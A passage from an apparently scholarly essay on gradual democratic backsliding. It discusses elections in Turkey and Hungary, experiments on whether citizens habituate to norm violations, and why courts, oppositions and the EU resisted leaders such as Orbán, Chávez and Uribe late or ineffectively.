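Turkey's presidential election of May 2023 looks like a counterexample to the idea that acquiescence ends when the benefits do. Official annual inflation had peaked at 85 percent the previous October and was still around 40 percent. In February, earthquakes had killed more than 50,000 people, and many Turks blamed lax building controls. Erdoğan nevertheless won 49.5 percent in the first round and 52 percent in the second against Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, the candidate of a broad opposition alliance.

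But voters were still getting economic benefits. Turkey's economy grew by more than 5 percent in 2022, because the government kept interest rates low while prices rose sharply. In the months before the vote, the government raised the minimum wage by 55 percent, let more than two million people retire early and gave households a month of free gas. Erdoğan also promised to rebuild hundreds of thousands of homes in the earthquake zone within a year, and he won most of the provinces there. Even so, the AKP's share of the parliamentary vote fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 36 percent.

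After the election, the central bank raised its interest rate from 8.5 percent to 50 percent, and credit became expensive. In the local elections of March 2024, the AKP came second nationally for the first time since its founding. Erdoğan was not on the ballot, so the comparison is imperfect, but the sequence fits the idea that cheap credit and handouts had delayed punishment by voters.

Hungary's government had less to hand out than Turkey's. Inflation exceeded 25 percent in early 2023, and Hungary's economy, unlike Turkey's, then barely grew for three years. Project Syndicate's *Why Orbán lost* (2026) argues that Orbán's way of governing contributed to the stagnation. Procurement rewarded insiders rather than productive firms, slower growth left less to redistribute, and the EU made its money increasingly conditional on the judicial independence and transparency that he resisted. Chatham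 House's *Hungary election* (2026) also attributes his defeat to stagnation, inflation, falling living standards and corruption. Both were published two days after the vote and infer what voters cared about rather than measuring it.

Four months before the election, DW reported, Orbán was trying to win voters back by offering so much in cash, tax cuts and benefits that Hungarian commentators called it a "tsunami of promises". In some polls the lead of Péter Magyar's Tisza party shrank from 10 points to 5, yet Tisza won almost 70 percent of the seats. The contrast with Turkey roughly fits Brender and Drazen's finding that voters in newer democracies, which both countries are, respond to growth over the whole term and pay less attention to inflation. But these are only two elections, and Magyar, a conservative who came from Orbán's camp, was also an easier choice for disappointed Fidesz voters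 than earlier challengers.

Corruption alone explains less. Hungarians had heard for years about Orbán's friends getting rich, and they still re-elected him in 2018 and 2022. Perhaps they minded the corruption more once their own incomes stopped rising.

Hungary's poorest places did not turn against Fidesz. *The Dependence Paradox* (Messing and Durst, 2026) shows that across the country's 3,155 settlements, the party's share of the vote was higher where more people had only an elementary education, although inflation had hit such people hardest. In a northern village on election day, Messing and Durst watched a local contractor check a list of voters outside the polling station, and saw money change hands at the sports field. They think people supported Fidesz partly because they feared losing their patrons if the government changed, and partly because many of them relied on state television.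 Figures for whole settlements cannot separate the two causes.

Venezuela's economy lost about three-quarters of its output between 2013 and 2021. The decline led voters to give the opposition control of the legislature in 2015, but the government stayed in power by force and by neutralising the legislature. From 2016 it also distributed boxes of subsidised food through committees that its supporters ran, so many families came to depend more on the government as the country grew poorer.

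### Real gains at each step

The Venezuelan clinics treated patients, Turkish hospitals improved, and Hungarian families paid less for gas. Someone could reasonably decide that such a gain mattered more than a change in how the state appoints judges, so these people were not necessarily all fooled.

In the earlier example, a government takes six steps that each do 4 units of harm. Suppose it now adds a benefit worth 5 to every step. A person who accepts all six ends up 6 units ahead, so even someone who foresaw the whole series would have no reason to resist. But the government can cancel the benefits more easily than voters can take back the power they gave up. If it later cancels half of the benefits, the same person is 9 units behind, despite having judged each step correctly, and no longer has the courts or fair elections to do much about it.

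Hungarians saw a small version of this in August 2022, four months after Orbán's government won re-election. The government limited reduced energy prices to an average household's consumption and charged several times as much for gas above that. The change was defensible because the war in Ukraine had made the old prices very expensive to maintain, but voters could not respond at a national election for almost four years.

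Many of the benefits also did not require the erosion. The government could have cut gas bills without a friendly constitutional court, and wages rose quickly in Romania and Czechia in the same years. Voters got the benefits and the erosion together because one party offered both and its rivals had discredited themselves.

Knowing all this would change little for a public worker in a small village, because one vote hardly affects who governs the country, while losing the mayor's goodwill could cost the family its income. Other sources of income and information may matter more. Messing and Durst report from their fieldwork in one northern county that the poor settlements that did vote for Tisza were typically places where civic groups had survived, or where local entrepreneurs had enough money to do without the mayor's patronage.

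## Do people get used to violations when they come gradually?

A public worker in a Hungarian village may have known what the government was doing and voted for it to keep a job. But many people who don't depend on patronage also tolerate violations, and a common explanation is that they have got used to them. If so, gradualness itself weakens resistance, because the same people would have objected if the same acts had come all at once. The candidate-choice experiments cannot test this, but a few studies have followed people through a series of violations.

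### What "getting used to it" can mean

Suppose a government puts a loyalist in charge of the state broadcaster, then stops advertising in a critical newspaper, then helps a friend buy the paper. Anna takes each event for ordinary business news and notices nothing wrong. Béla notices and disapproves every time, but the sale of the newspaper makes him less angry than the appointment did. Psychologists call this desensitization. Csilla was shocked at first but now thinks all governments treat the press this way. This is normalization, in which people revise their idea of what is ordinary or acceptable.

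If all three were given a full account of the facts, Anna would be alarmed, Béla would agree that the violations were bad but do nothing, and Csilla would not see why anyone was concerned. Better reporting would therefore help Anna but do little for the other two. Writers on gradual erosion often fail to distinguish these reactions, and use evidence of one to support claims about another.

### The argument from habituation

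In *Why People Fail to Notice Horrors Around Them* (2024), the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the law professor Cass Sunstein argue that people habituate to corruption, oppression and extremism. Habituation is the brain's tendency to respond less and less to things that stay constant or change slowly. Someone who walks into a café, for example, stops smelling the coffee within about 20 minutes. Sharot and Sunstein argue that a threat that grows slowly therefore provokes less emotion and less resistance than a sudden one. In July 2025 they applied the argument to democratic decline in a *Science Advances* piece that Science Media Centre Spain's *People can habituate to democratic decline* (2025) classifies as an editorial.

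Their best experimental evidence comes from Sharot's own laboratory. Volunteers had repeated chances to lie for money at another person's expense while researchers recorded their brain activity. The volunteers began by cheating for a few cents and gradually told bigger lies, while the response in parts of the brain that signal emotion grew weaker. This shows people adapting to gradual escalation, but in their own dishonesty, which earned them money. A citizen who watches a government take over a court is in a different position.

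Sharot and Sunstein also cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which volunteers gave another person what they believed were electric shocks, raising the voltage a little each time. They doubt that so many would have obeyed if the strongest shock had come first. That is plausible, but they cite no version of the experiment that began with a strong shock. Milgram reported that many volunteers sweated, trembled and stuttered as they went on, which does not look like fading emotion. In his first published version, nobody refused until 300 volts, when the victim began pounding on the wall. The small steps may have kept people going, but a conspicuous event still made some stop.

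Their political evidence is the testimony that a German who had lived under the Nazis later gave to the writer Milton Mayer. The man said that each act was only a little worse than the one before, and that millions would have been shocked if the worst had come straight after the first. His account describes the hypothesis well, but it is one man's explanation, after the event, of why people like him had not resisted, and it is a more comfortable explanation than fear or agreement.

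The philosopher Fernando Broncano told Science Media Centre Spain that he found the argument solid, and compared the process to littering in a park, which increases once litter has piled up. But people may litter in a dirty park because they see that others have, which is closer to normalization than to habituation, as when people stop noticing the smell of coffee. Sharot and Sunstein's hypothesis is reasonable, but the direct tests of it come from other researchers' studies.

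### Steps that do not look like threats

In *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding* (2022), the political scientist Katherine Clayton tested whether people recognise "groundwork", her term for an early step that makes a later abuse possible. In August 2022 she asked 2,914 American adults to read about a party in another state's legislature. Some read that the party had passed a law letting the legislature review the counting of ballots and accept or reject the results, an idea taken from a bill in Arizona. Others also read that the party then lost an election, claimed with very little evidence that it had been rigged, and used the law to reject the result. A control group read about an action that did not threaten democracy.

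| What people read about | Saw a threat to democracy | Supported the action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless action | 43.8% | 58.4% |
| Groundwork law | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| Groundwork law, then its use to reject a result | 75.1% | about a third |

Most people saw a threat in the law before anyone had abused it. But 44 percent also saw a threat in the harmless action, so alarm is best measured as the increase over that level. The law alone raised alarm by 21 points, about two-thirds of the 31-point increase when the law was followed by its abuse. People may be worse at spotting this kind of groundwork in general, because a law that lets politicians reject election results is fairly blatant. The threat is much less obvious in a change to how parliament nominates judges, like Hungary's in 2010.

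Recognising an action as a threat also did not stop people from supporting it. Partisans' support for each action was 25 to 45 points higher when their own party had taken it. In a second experiment, Clayton added a politician's statement that the law would strengthen democracy. People then saw the law as less of a threat and supported it more. Bor and Mazepus found that such claims had little effect in news articles that also quoted critics, so the claims may work best when nobody answers them.

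People in long-established democracies may be especially slow to see a threat. *How Citizens' Experience of Democracy Can Actually Pave the Way* (2025), a short commentary, argues that a stable past gives citizens of Western Europe a false sense of security, because people judge risks partly from their own experience. That false sense of security would make people miss even the first violation, so the effect does not require a long series of them.

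*Support for authoritarianism and use of force* reports a mid-2025 survey of 8,248 US adults in which 61 percent said there was a serious threat to American democracy, and 88 percent thought it very or extremely important that the country remain a democracy. The 61 percent did not necessarily recognise the same violations, because a president's opponents and supporters can agree that democracy is in danger while blaming each other.

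### Repeated exposure

To find out whether repetition dulls people's reactions, researchers need to measure the same people more than once. In *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 2,000 people repeatedly in October 2020, just before the American presidential election. Participants read 20 of Donald Trump's real tweets in one survey and 20 more in another a few days later. Half of the tweets were innocuous and the same for everyone. For the other half, participants were randomly assigned to read additional ordinary presidential statements, attacks on the integrity of the election, or tweets that departed from presidential custom in other ways. Another survey followed about a week later.

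Clayton and colleagues tested for normalization by asking people whether it was accurate to say that presidential candidates accept the outcome of elections even if they narrowly lose. If people had come to see Trump's attacks as normal, they should have become less sure that the statement was accurate. They did not become less sure, whichever tweets they had read and whatever they thought of Trump.

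The evidence for desensitization was mixed. Among people who read the norm-breaking tweets, anger and anxiety fell by between 0.06 and 0.08 points on a four-point scale from the first batch to the second. In the last survey, they also reacted to new attacks on the election with about 0.15 points less anger than people who had read only ordinary tweets. With so many comparisons, some would look significant by chance. After Clayton and colleagues corrected for this, only two declines remained significant, both among people who disapproved of Trump. If the effect is real, it weakens the anger of the people most likely to resist, but two results out of so many are weak evidence.

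These respondents had already lived through almost four years of such tweets, so they may have got used to them before the experiment began. The test for normalization was also narrow, because someone may know that losing candidates have traditionally conceded and still have come to think it hardly matters whether they do.

The tweets affected Trump's supporters differently. Among people who approved of him, reading the attacks on the election reduced trust in elections by 0.24 standard deviations and made people more likely to believe that elections were rigged. Among those who disapproved, trust rose by 0.11. The supporters had come to believe the accusation rather than got used to a violation, and that belief would make it seem reasonable to reject the result.

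A single exposure to norm violations does not seem to make people more tolerant of them. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (Huttunen and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,537 people in Britain and the United States. Some read about an invented politician who lied, incited violence and tried to expand his power, and others read about one who respected the norms. The two groups did not differ significantly in how acceptable they then found such behaviour. People were more tolerant when the researchers had asked them to judge honesty by a speaker's sincerity rather than by the facts.

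Most changes in opinion over a president's whole term don't seem to be normalization. The partisan gap over closing Congress tended to widen the longer a president stayed in office, and Littvay and colleagues suggest, as one of several possible reasons, that the president's supporters forget what life was like under an opposing president. But both parties' views shifted quickly when the presidency changed hands in 2021, and people who had revised their idea of what is normal should not have changed their minds so fast. The exception was Republicans' growing acceptance of candidates who reject election results.

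### When a shock brings relief

Voters may also reward an incumbent for doing less damage than they had feared. *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo and Prato, 2023) presents a model in which this happens even though most voters and politicians dislike violations of democratic norms.

The incumbent first decides whether to challenge a norm, for instance by disputing the head of state's power over appointments. If he does, he chooses how far to go, *d*. Full escalation means *d* = 1, and a partial retreat means *d* = *δ*, a smaller number that depends on how well courts and other institutions can limit the damage. A voter's ideology is *θ*, which is positive if she likes the direction of the incumbent's policies. Her payoff is *θ* if he leaves the norm alone and *θ*(1 + *d*) − *d* if he challenges it. The challenge adds *θd* because it lets him carry his policy further, and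 subtracts *d* because every voter dislikes the violation itself.

Voters form their expectations after the challenge but before they know how far he will go. They then judge him on the outcome, plus *η* times the difference between the outcome and what they expected. Suppose they think he will escalate fully with probability *p*, and he retreats instead. He ends up more popular than if he had respected the norm whenever *ηp*(1 − *δ*) is greater than *δ*. The left side measures voters' relief, and the right side measures the harm he has done.

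For example, let *δ* be 0.2, *p* be 60 percent and *η* be 1, with voters' ideologies spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5. An incumbent who respects the norm has 50 percent support. If he challenges it and then retreats, voters' relief is 0.48 and the harm is 0.2, so his support rises to 63 percent. If he escalates fully, it falls to 31 percent. He gains from retreating because voters dislike what they thought he would do. They are still averse to violations, so this is neither desensitization nor normalization in the sense of accepting the act.

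The tactic depends on voters being unsure what the incumbent will do. In this example, the gain disappears once voters put the chance of full escalation below 25 percent, so an incumbent who always backed down would soon stop getting credit for it. Grillo and Prato therefore expect the tactic to work best where parties are weak and voters cannot tell from a leader's party what he is likely to do. Strong institutions do not necessarily prevent it, because for a given *p* they reduce the harm that a challenge does and increase the relief when it fails. Polarization makes voters respond less to anything the incumbent does, so Grillo and Prato expect it to make mild violations rarer and severe ones more common.

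Their main example is Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister in 2018 and 2019. He opened investigations into judges who had ruled against him, threatened to remove a journalist's police protection, and fought President Sergio Mattarella over the choice of a finance minister. The rulings stood, the journalist kept the protection, and a less controversial minister took the post. Salvini's approval rating rose by 9 points during the clash with Mattarella, and his party's support almost doubled in little over a year. Mattarella's rating stayed well above his, so voters had hardly turned against the presidency. The timing fits the model, but Salvini was also campaigning hard against immigration then, so we can't tell from the polls whether his support grew out of relief or agreement with his policies.

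### The same six acts in different orders

The habituation argument implies that a leader should start with mild violations and build up. Grillo and Prato's model suggests that starting with a severe one could help, because whatever follows will look better by comparison. The political scientist Eddy Yeung compared the two approaches in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (2025). In January 2024, Yeung asked 4,234 American adults to imagine a governor of their state who shared their party and their views on education funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana.

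The governor then took six actions, three months apart in the story. After each one, people said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which some states allow before a term ends. An earlier survey of 1,568 people had rated how harmful each action was to democracy. From mildest to most severe, the governor

- barred election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities that help to run elections,
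- supervised police investigations of politicians,
- banned rallies in the state capital by extremists from the other party,
- ruled by executive order when the other party's legislators blocked a bill,
- signed a redistricting plan that gave the governor's party extra seats,
- proposed abolishing the bipartisan election commission.

One group read these in rising order of severity, another in falling order and a third in a mixed order. A control group read about a controversial but democratic governor who vetoed a bill, delayed the budget and served constituents badly.

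| Order of the six violations | Increase in the chance of recall in any period, compared with the control group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Falling severity | 81% | 63% to 101% |
| Mixed | 43% | 29% to 59% |
| Rising severity | 37% | 24% to 52% |

These are relative increases among people who had not yet voted for recall, averaged over the six periods. The order mattered most at the start. When the governor began with the most severe act, 52 percent voted for recall at once, and about 68 percent had after two acts. When the governor began with the mildest act, 30 percent voted for recall at once, and 46 percent had after two.

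Gradual escalation delayed votes to recall the governor but did not prevent them. By the end, only 18 to 19 percent of people had never voted for recall, whichever order they saw, compared with 40 percent in the control group. This is the best evidence here against the idea that people get used to violations that come gradually. If the mild violations had made the later ones easier to accept, the rising order should have left more people who never voted for recall than the other order did.

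Escalating gradually was also not clearly better for the governor than committing the violations in a mixed order. People were 4 percent less likely to vote for recall in any period under the rising order than under the mixed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yeung had predicted that the rising order would protect the governor best. A leader seems to get most of the advantage by not starting with the worst violation.

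The governor in Yeung's study did worst by starting with the worst violation, but this does not refute Grillo and Prato. In their model, the incumbent gains by backing down. Yeung's governor kept committing new violations, and many people had already voted for recall before they could feel any relief.

Yeung suggests two reasons why the severe start provoked a faster reaction. People may rely heavily on their first impression of a governor, or they may add up the violations until they have seen enough. Adding up alone does not easily explain the result, because the two mildest acts together moved fewer people than the single worst one. The earlier survey rated the mildest act at 50 out of 100 for harm and the most severe at 68, so the two mildest acts totaled at least 100. Either first impressions matter more, or some people react only when a single act is severe enough, however many milder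 ones they have seen.

The experiment probably exaggerates how readily people would remove a real leader of their own party. Even in the control group, 60 percent voted at some point to recall a governor who had done nothing undemocratic, and the violations raised that share by about 21 percentage points. Participants had no attachment to the governor, the governor offered no excuses, and voting for recall did not mean electing someone from the other party. In experiments where people choose between two candidates, punishing a violation usually does mean voting for the other party, and voters are much more forgiving.

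More importantly, nothing the governor did weakened the recall vote. In the earlier example of a government taking six harmful steps, each completed step cut the chance that resistance would succeed by 20 percentage points. If that had been true here, the falling order would have produced a majority for recall after one act, when the chance of success was 80 percent. The rising order would have produced one after three acts at the earliest, when the chance was down to 40 percent. The delay did the governor little good in the experiment, but a similar delay could decide the outcome in a country where the early steps change the courts or the electoral law.

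Hungary shows that a leader can also start with severe measures if voters have no early chance to respond. Orbán's government made its biggest changes within two years of taking office, and Hungarians had no recall vote.

The acts were also close together in severity, and none was trivial. Yeung points out that their 18-point range makes the large effect of order more impressive. But the experiment can't show what happens when the first steps look harmless to nearly everyone, as they do in Clayton's groundwork and many real cases. People also read all six acts in one sitting, with no ordinary news in between, so they had no time to forget the early violations or get used to living with them. And every group saw the violations one at a time, so the experiment does not compare gradual erosion with the same harm done all at once.

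### Learning from other people what is normal

A person may also come to accept a violation because other people seem to accept it. This would be normalization, but it depends more on how others seem to react than on how many violations the person has witnessed.

It is usually hard to tell whether friends influence each other's politics or chose each other because they already agreed. Dahlum, Hanson and colleagues (2025), in *Is Support for Authoritarian Rule Contagious?*, avoided this problem by studying Norwegian army recruits, whom the army randomly assigned to rooms for eight weeks of basic training. More than 1,300 recruits said beforehand how far they agreed that it is important to have a strong leader who gets things done, even by bypassing parliament and elections. Eight weeks later, their answers had moved towards those of their roommates. Even recruits who had started with little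 sympathy for strong leaders became more open to them if their roommates were.

Roommates could have influenced each other through their arguments or personalities, so Dahlum and colleagues also tested the effect of information alone. They gave recruits true but selective summaries of the first survey, which made support for strong leaders look fairly common or fairly rare. Recruits shifted their answers to match, as did 1,500 members of the Norwegian public and more than 25,000 people in over 29 countries.

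Dahlum and colleagues think this could produce a cascade, in which people discover that others are more open to authoritarian rule than they had assumed, adopt the view and pass it on. That might explain why support for a strongman can rise suddenly after years of slow change. But recruits with strongly democratic roommates also became more democratic, and training did not make recruits more authoritarian on average. Andreas Kotsadam, one of the researchers, said in *Anti-democratic attitudes are highly contagious, new psychology study finds* (Dolan, 2026) that they do not know how long the changes last or whether people were conforming, learning or being persuaded. Young soldiers who share a room are also more exposed to one another than most people are.

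People may learn from others how to react to a violation as well as what to think of it. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* proposes that people who watch how others respond to a few violations work out a general rule, which they can apply to violations they have never seen. The paper concerns everyday norms rather than politics, but if citizens do the same in politics, they could learn from each unprotested violation that protest is not expected, even if they still think the government is wrong.

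Politicians and officials may get used to violations before the public does. *Dodging the autocratic bullet* (Abels, Huttunen and colleagues, 2024) applies a "drift-to-danger" model from the study of industrial accidents. Staff at a plant under pressure to save money take a small shortcut, nothing goes wrong, and the shortcut becomes normal practice, which makes way for the next one. Politicians under pressure to win could drift in the same way, with each unpunished breach making the next seem less risky. Abels and colleagues found that norm violations by elites were a key cause in all the democratic near misses they studied. But near misses can't be used to estimate how often elites break norms without endangering democracy, and Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, regards as anecdotal the evidence that the erosion of elite norms decides whether democracies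 survive.

Americans had mostly not adopted their leaders' undemocratic positions. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, the paper behind the Polarization Research Lab's figures on support for violating democratic norms, calls this remarkable because partisans readily follow their leaders on other matters. They did, however, become more willing during the survey period to put party loyalty above the Constitution. The paper also concludes that politicians do not need public support to start eroding democracy. They may need only the cooperation of colleagues and officials who have stopped objecting.

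## Why do courts, parties and oppositions resist too late?

Many judges, legislators and party leaders have resisted an incumbent only when it no longer helped, and some acted early in ways that made matters worse. Yet they are better placed than voters to stop gradual change, because they read the bills and know the rules, and a single ruling or vote can block a measure without a mass protest.

### What sixteen cases can establish

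In *Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman explain the process in three steps. First, politics polarizes over identity as well as policy, which weakens the centre and helps an autocrat win office. The autocrat's party then gains control of the legislature, which can appoint loyal judges and rewrite the laws on courts, media and elections. Finally, the government commits small, legally ambiguous abuses. Each one gives it more power for the next, and the ambiguity often keeps people from seeing what is happening until it is too late. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), they add that these abuses divide the opposition.

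The theory draws on 16 countries whose V-Dem scores for liberal democracy had fallen significantly from their peak. The evidence is strongest for the role of the legislature. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman 2025) reports that the ruling party and its allies controlled the legislature in 14 of the 16, all except Brazil and the United States. It also compares a longer list of 22 backsliding countries with 13 where leaders of doubtful commitment to democracy took office but did little lasting damage. The governing party won a majority of seats at some point in 20 of the 22, but reached half in only three of the 13.

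The difference is large, but the figures probably exaggerate it. Kaufman used each party's best result, and backsliding can itself make a party dominant. Venezuela's ruling party counts as having 100 percent of the seats because the opposition boycotted an election. The two groups differ much less in polarization. V-Dem estimates that Bulgaria, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia were almost as polarized as Hungary and Poland.

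The sixteen cases cannot show that gradual erosion disorients opponents. Haggard and Kaufman define backsliding as incremental and leave out coups, so there is no sudden case for comparison. Many of these oppositions were also divided before the abuses began. The claim that gradual erosion weakens institutions is easier to support, because a government that has taken over a court can do things the old judges would have blocked. There is less evidence that opponents were confused. Hungarian critics objected within weeks, and Hugo Chávez's opponents tried to overthrow him in his fourth year as president.

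One pattern does suggest that ambiguity protects a leader. Kaufman finds that attempts to get around presidential term limits gave opponents something to rally against in Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Zambia. Term limits are easy to understand, so people can see when a president is trying to escape one. But they are not a reliable protection, as Chávez and Nicaragua's Daniel Ortega both got rid of theirs.

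### When a drastic response backfires

Opponents who suspect a threat still have to decide how forcefully to respond. Cleary and Öztürk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, give the example of a president who bypasses the legislature by decree. Opponents will regret not resisting if this is the start of a plan to sideline the legislature for good. But if it is an ordinary quarrel, treating it as a threat to democracy wastes their resources, may provoke the president into going further, and may make them look like the more dangerous side to the public.

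Cleary and Öztürk call it moderate for opponents to try to block a particular measure or win the next election, and radical to try to remove the leader in some other way. In all five countries they compared, most opponents began with moderate methods, partly because they expected to win the next election. After the leader won again, opponents in Turkey, Thailand and Venezuela turned to radical methods, and democracy broke down in all three.

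In Turkey the first radical response came through the courts. In 2008, soon after the AKP moved to allow headscarves in universities, the chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to ban the party and its leaders. Six of the eleven judges voted to close the party, one fewer than the law required, so the court cut the party's public funding instead. Many people, including EU officials, saw the case as an attempted coup by lawyers. When rumours of a second case spread in 2010, the AKP proposed the judicial changes that voters approved that September. Erdoğan later used his influence over the courts to prosecute opponents. Cleary and Öztürk concede that he might have gone after the courts anyway, but they doubt that so many liberals would have supported him.

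Moderates can also suffer for what others do. In July 2016, officers linked to the Gülen movement, a religious network once allied with Erdoğan, attempted a coup. The opposition parties stood against it, and it failed within hours. Erdoğan's approval rose to 68 percent. His government then expelled around 100,000 public employees and jailed opposition politicians. Less than a year after the coup attempt, he won the referendum on a presidential system.

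In Thailand, a radical response did remove the leader. Opposition parties boycotted an election in April 2006 to create a crisis, and in September the army overthrew the prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra. His allies won the next election, the conflict resumed, and the army took power again in 2014.

In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa's opponents stayed moderate. When a crowd at a 2015 protest chanted for him to go, Jaime Nebot, the mayor leading the protest, told them they would have to remove him at the ballot box. Correa did not run in 2017, and his successor restored presidential term limits in 2018.

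Moderation worked less well in Bolivia. In 2016 voters refused to lift the limit on presidential terms, but the constitutional court lifted it the next year, ruling that it violated Evo Morales's human rights. After a disputed election in 2019, Morales resigned under pressure from protesters and the army. His party won an election in October 2020 and took office, so Cleary and Öztürk were too pessimistic when they judged a quick return to democracy unlikely.

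Radical tactics may be a symptom of democratic breakdown as well as a cause. Opponents are more likely to try to overthrow a leader who is already determined to destroy democracy, and such a leader might succeed whatever they did. A comparison of five countries is too small to rule this out. The evidence that radical tactics contribute to breakdown is stronger where a particular response gave the leader something he had lacked, as when the failed attempt to ban Erdoğan's party gained him liberal allies.

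### Venezuela and Colombia

*Opposition at the Margins* (Gamboa 2017) compares Álvaro Uribe, Colombia's right-wing president from 2002 to 2010, with Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez. Both tried to weaken the courts and legislature and stay in office, and Uribe looked at least as likely to succeed. He was popular throughout, his government bought legislators and spied on judges, and his opponents held only about a quarter of the seats in Congress. Chávez's approval had fallen to 35 percent by February 2002, and his opponents had at least a third of the seats, most private media, allies in the army and influence over the state oil company.

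They used these advantages to try to force him out. In April 2002 they turned a mass protest into a coup. The new rulers closed the legislature and annulled the constitution. This split their own side, and Chávez returned to power two days later. By June his approval had risen to 45 percent, and by September he had demoted or removed about 200 officers.

That December the opposition called a general strike, which cost the economy $4.5 billion in two months. Chávez outlasted it and replaced about 18,000 oil company employees with loyalists. The opposition therefore lost its say over the company's money just as oil prices began to rise.

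In 2005, after losing the vote to recall Chávez, the opposition boycotted the legislative election. Polls suggested it could have won about 30 percent of the seats, but Chávez's side won every seat. The average time to pass a government bill fell from 217 days to 37 in the new legislature.

Colombia's opposition could not outvote Uribe, so it slowed him down. In 2002 he proposed a referendum that would have replaced Congress with a smaller, single-chamber legislature and triggered immediate elections. Opponents insisted on separate recorded votes on all sixteen questions, which gave other legislators time to remove the single chamber and the early elections from the proposal. The opposition then urged people to abstain, and most of the questions failed for lack of turnout. Venezuela's opposition also used a boycott, but it was trying to bring down a president, whereas Colombia's boycott aimed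 only to defeat a proposal.

The comparison is not as close as Gamboa suggests. Before Venezuela's opposition turned radical, Chávez had already replaced the constitution, and his allies had dismissed legislators and judges. Uribe never managed anything similar. Some of Gamboa's evidence also comes from politicians judging decisions in hindsight. But the opposition lost officers, oil workers and seats as a direct result of the coup, the strike and the boycott. Even if Chávez would have won anyway, these tactics made it easier for him.

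### Why judges and party colleagues wait

In one model described earlier, a court defers to the executive to keep emergency powers available. Many real judges have a simpler reason to defer, because presidents can retaliate against them. I-CONnect's *Colombian judges stop Alvaro Uribe's reelection plans* reports that Niger's president disbanded a constitutional court that had ruled against his re-election, and that Alberto Fujimori had Peruvian judges impeached for ruling against his.

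Gamboa, interviewed by Gultasli in *By the Time the Authoritarian Threat Becomes Evident, It's Usually Too Late*, argued that a court needs public legitimacy to stop a popular president. The court is also safer relying on established rules than on a new theory. A cautious court may therefore let early steps pass until the government makes a clear legal mistake.

In October 2005 Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted the first step, an amendment that allowed Uribe a second term. The Supreme Court later found that a legislator had taken a bribe to help pass the amendment, according to JURIST's *Colombia constitutional court strikes down Uribe third term referendum law* (2010).

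In August 2008 Uribe's supporters proposed a referendum on letting him run for a third term. Opponents in Congress demanded recorded votes on almost everything, including a minute's silence for a dead colleague, and kept the bill there for more than a year. They used the time to gather evidence that its promoters had broken the limits on campaign funding.

On 26 February 2010 the court struck down the referendum law by seven votes to two. The promoters had reportedly spent six times the legal maximum. The government had called a special session of the House just after midnight, using a decree it did not publish until the following afternoon. The bill had passed its last House vote with one vote to spare, thanks to five members whose original party had barred them from voting on it. The court also held that a third term would replace a basic principle of the constitution, which Congress had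 no power to do, but the procedural flaws were much harder to dispute.

Uribe said he would respect the decision, according to AS/COA's *Colombian Court Blocks Third Term for Uribe*. The presidential election was three months away, so he had no time to try again. The court stopped him, though the opposition in Congress caused the delay and supplied much of the evidence. Kaufman credits Congress with stopping him, but Congress had passed the bill.

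The court was also hard to capture, because Colombia's president proposes candidates for only three of its nine seats. Two of Uribe's three nominees voted for the referendum, so a court with more of his nominees might have allowed it.

Venezuela's government took control of the supreme court before the question of unlimited re-election arose. In August 2002 the court, where opponents of Chávez held half of the twenty seats, cleared officers who had taken part in the coup against him, reasoning that they had only filled a power vacuum. This gave the government grounds to call the judges partisan. Opposition legislators spent more than a year delaying a bill to enlarge the court and make judges easier to dismiss, but it passed in 2004. In 2007 voters rejected a package of changes that included unlimited re-election. Chávez held another referendum on re-election in 2009, and the court, by then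 full of loyalists, did not block it.

A leader's own party can often stop him more easily than judges can, but its members usually owe him their seats, and anyone who defects alone may lose their career. Those who break away often have something to gain. In the Dominican Republic, rivals inside the ruling party joined the opposition to deny President Danilo Medina a third term. In Colombia, Uribe's former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, won the presidency once Uribe could not run. Term limits may therefore help partly because ambitious colleagues need the leader to leave on time. Hungary had no limit on a prime minister's terms, so nobody in Fidesz could expect Orbán's job by a certain date.

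Radical opposition can also discourage defections. Before the Venezuelan coup, legislators who deserted Chávez had raised his opponents' share of the seats from 34 to 48 percent. A journalist told Gamboa that many of Chávez's opponents would have stayed in the government if the coup had not given Chávez reasons to remove them.

### The European Union and Hungary

The European Union had less to fear from Orbán than Hungarian judges did, and it saw the problem early. In January 2012 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened three legal cases against Hungary. In July 2013 the European Parliament adopted a report objecting to both particular laws and the overall pattern of constitutional changes. But the EU's strongest legal tools applied to particular laws.

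The Commission could take Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking a specific EU rule. No rule clearly covered the takeover of a national judiciary, so the Commission challenged the lower retirement age for judges as age discrimination at work. It won within a year, but the remedy treated the judges as unfairly dismissed employees. They could return to the bench or take compensation, but they could not reclaim their leadership posts. The judgment also left in place the official who had chosen many of the replacements. In 2013 the Commission closed the case, satisfied that Hungary had complied.

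A later Polish case shows how much the timing and legal grounds mattered. In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age of its Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. By then the Court of Justice had held that the EU treaties require national courts to be independent. That October it ordered Poland to let the judges keep working while the case continued, and they went back to work.

Article 7 of the EU treaty allows governments to suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the others agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. The European Parliament did not start the procedure against Hungary until September 2018, probably in part because Orbán's party, Fidesz, belonged to the Parliament's largest group, the European People's Party, which had an interest in keeping Fidesz's seats. By then Poland's government faced the same procedure, and the two governments promised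 to veto sanctions against each other. The other governments held hearings on Hungary, but by the time Orbán lost office in 2026 they had not even voted on whether there was a clear risk of a serious breach.

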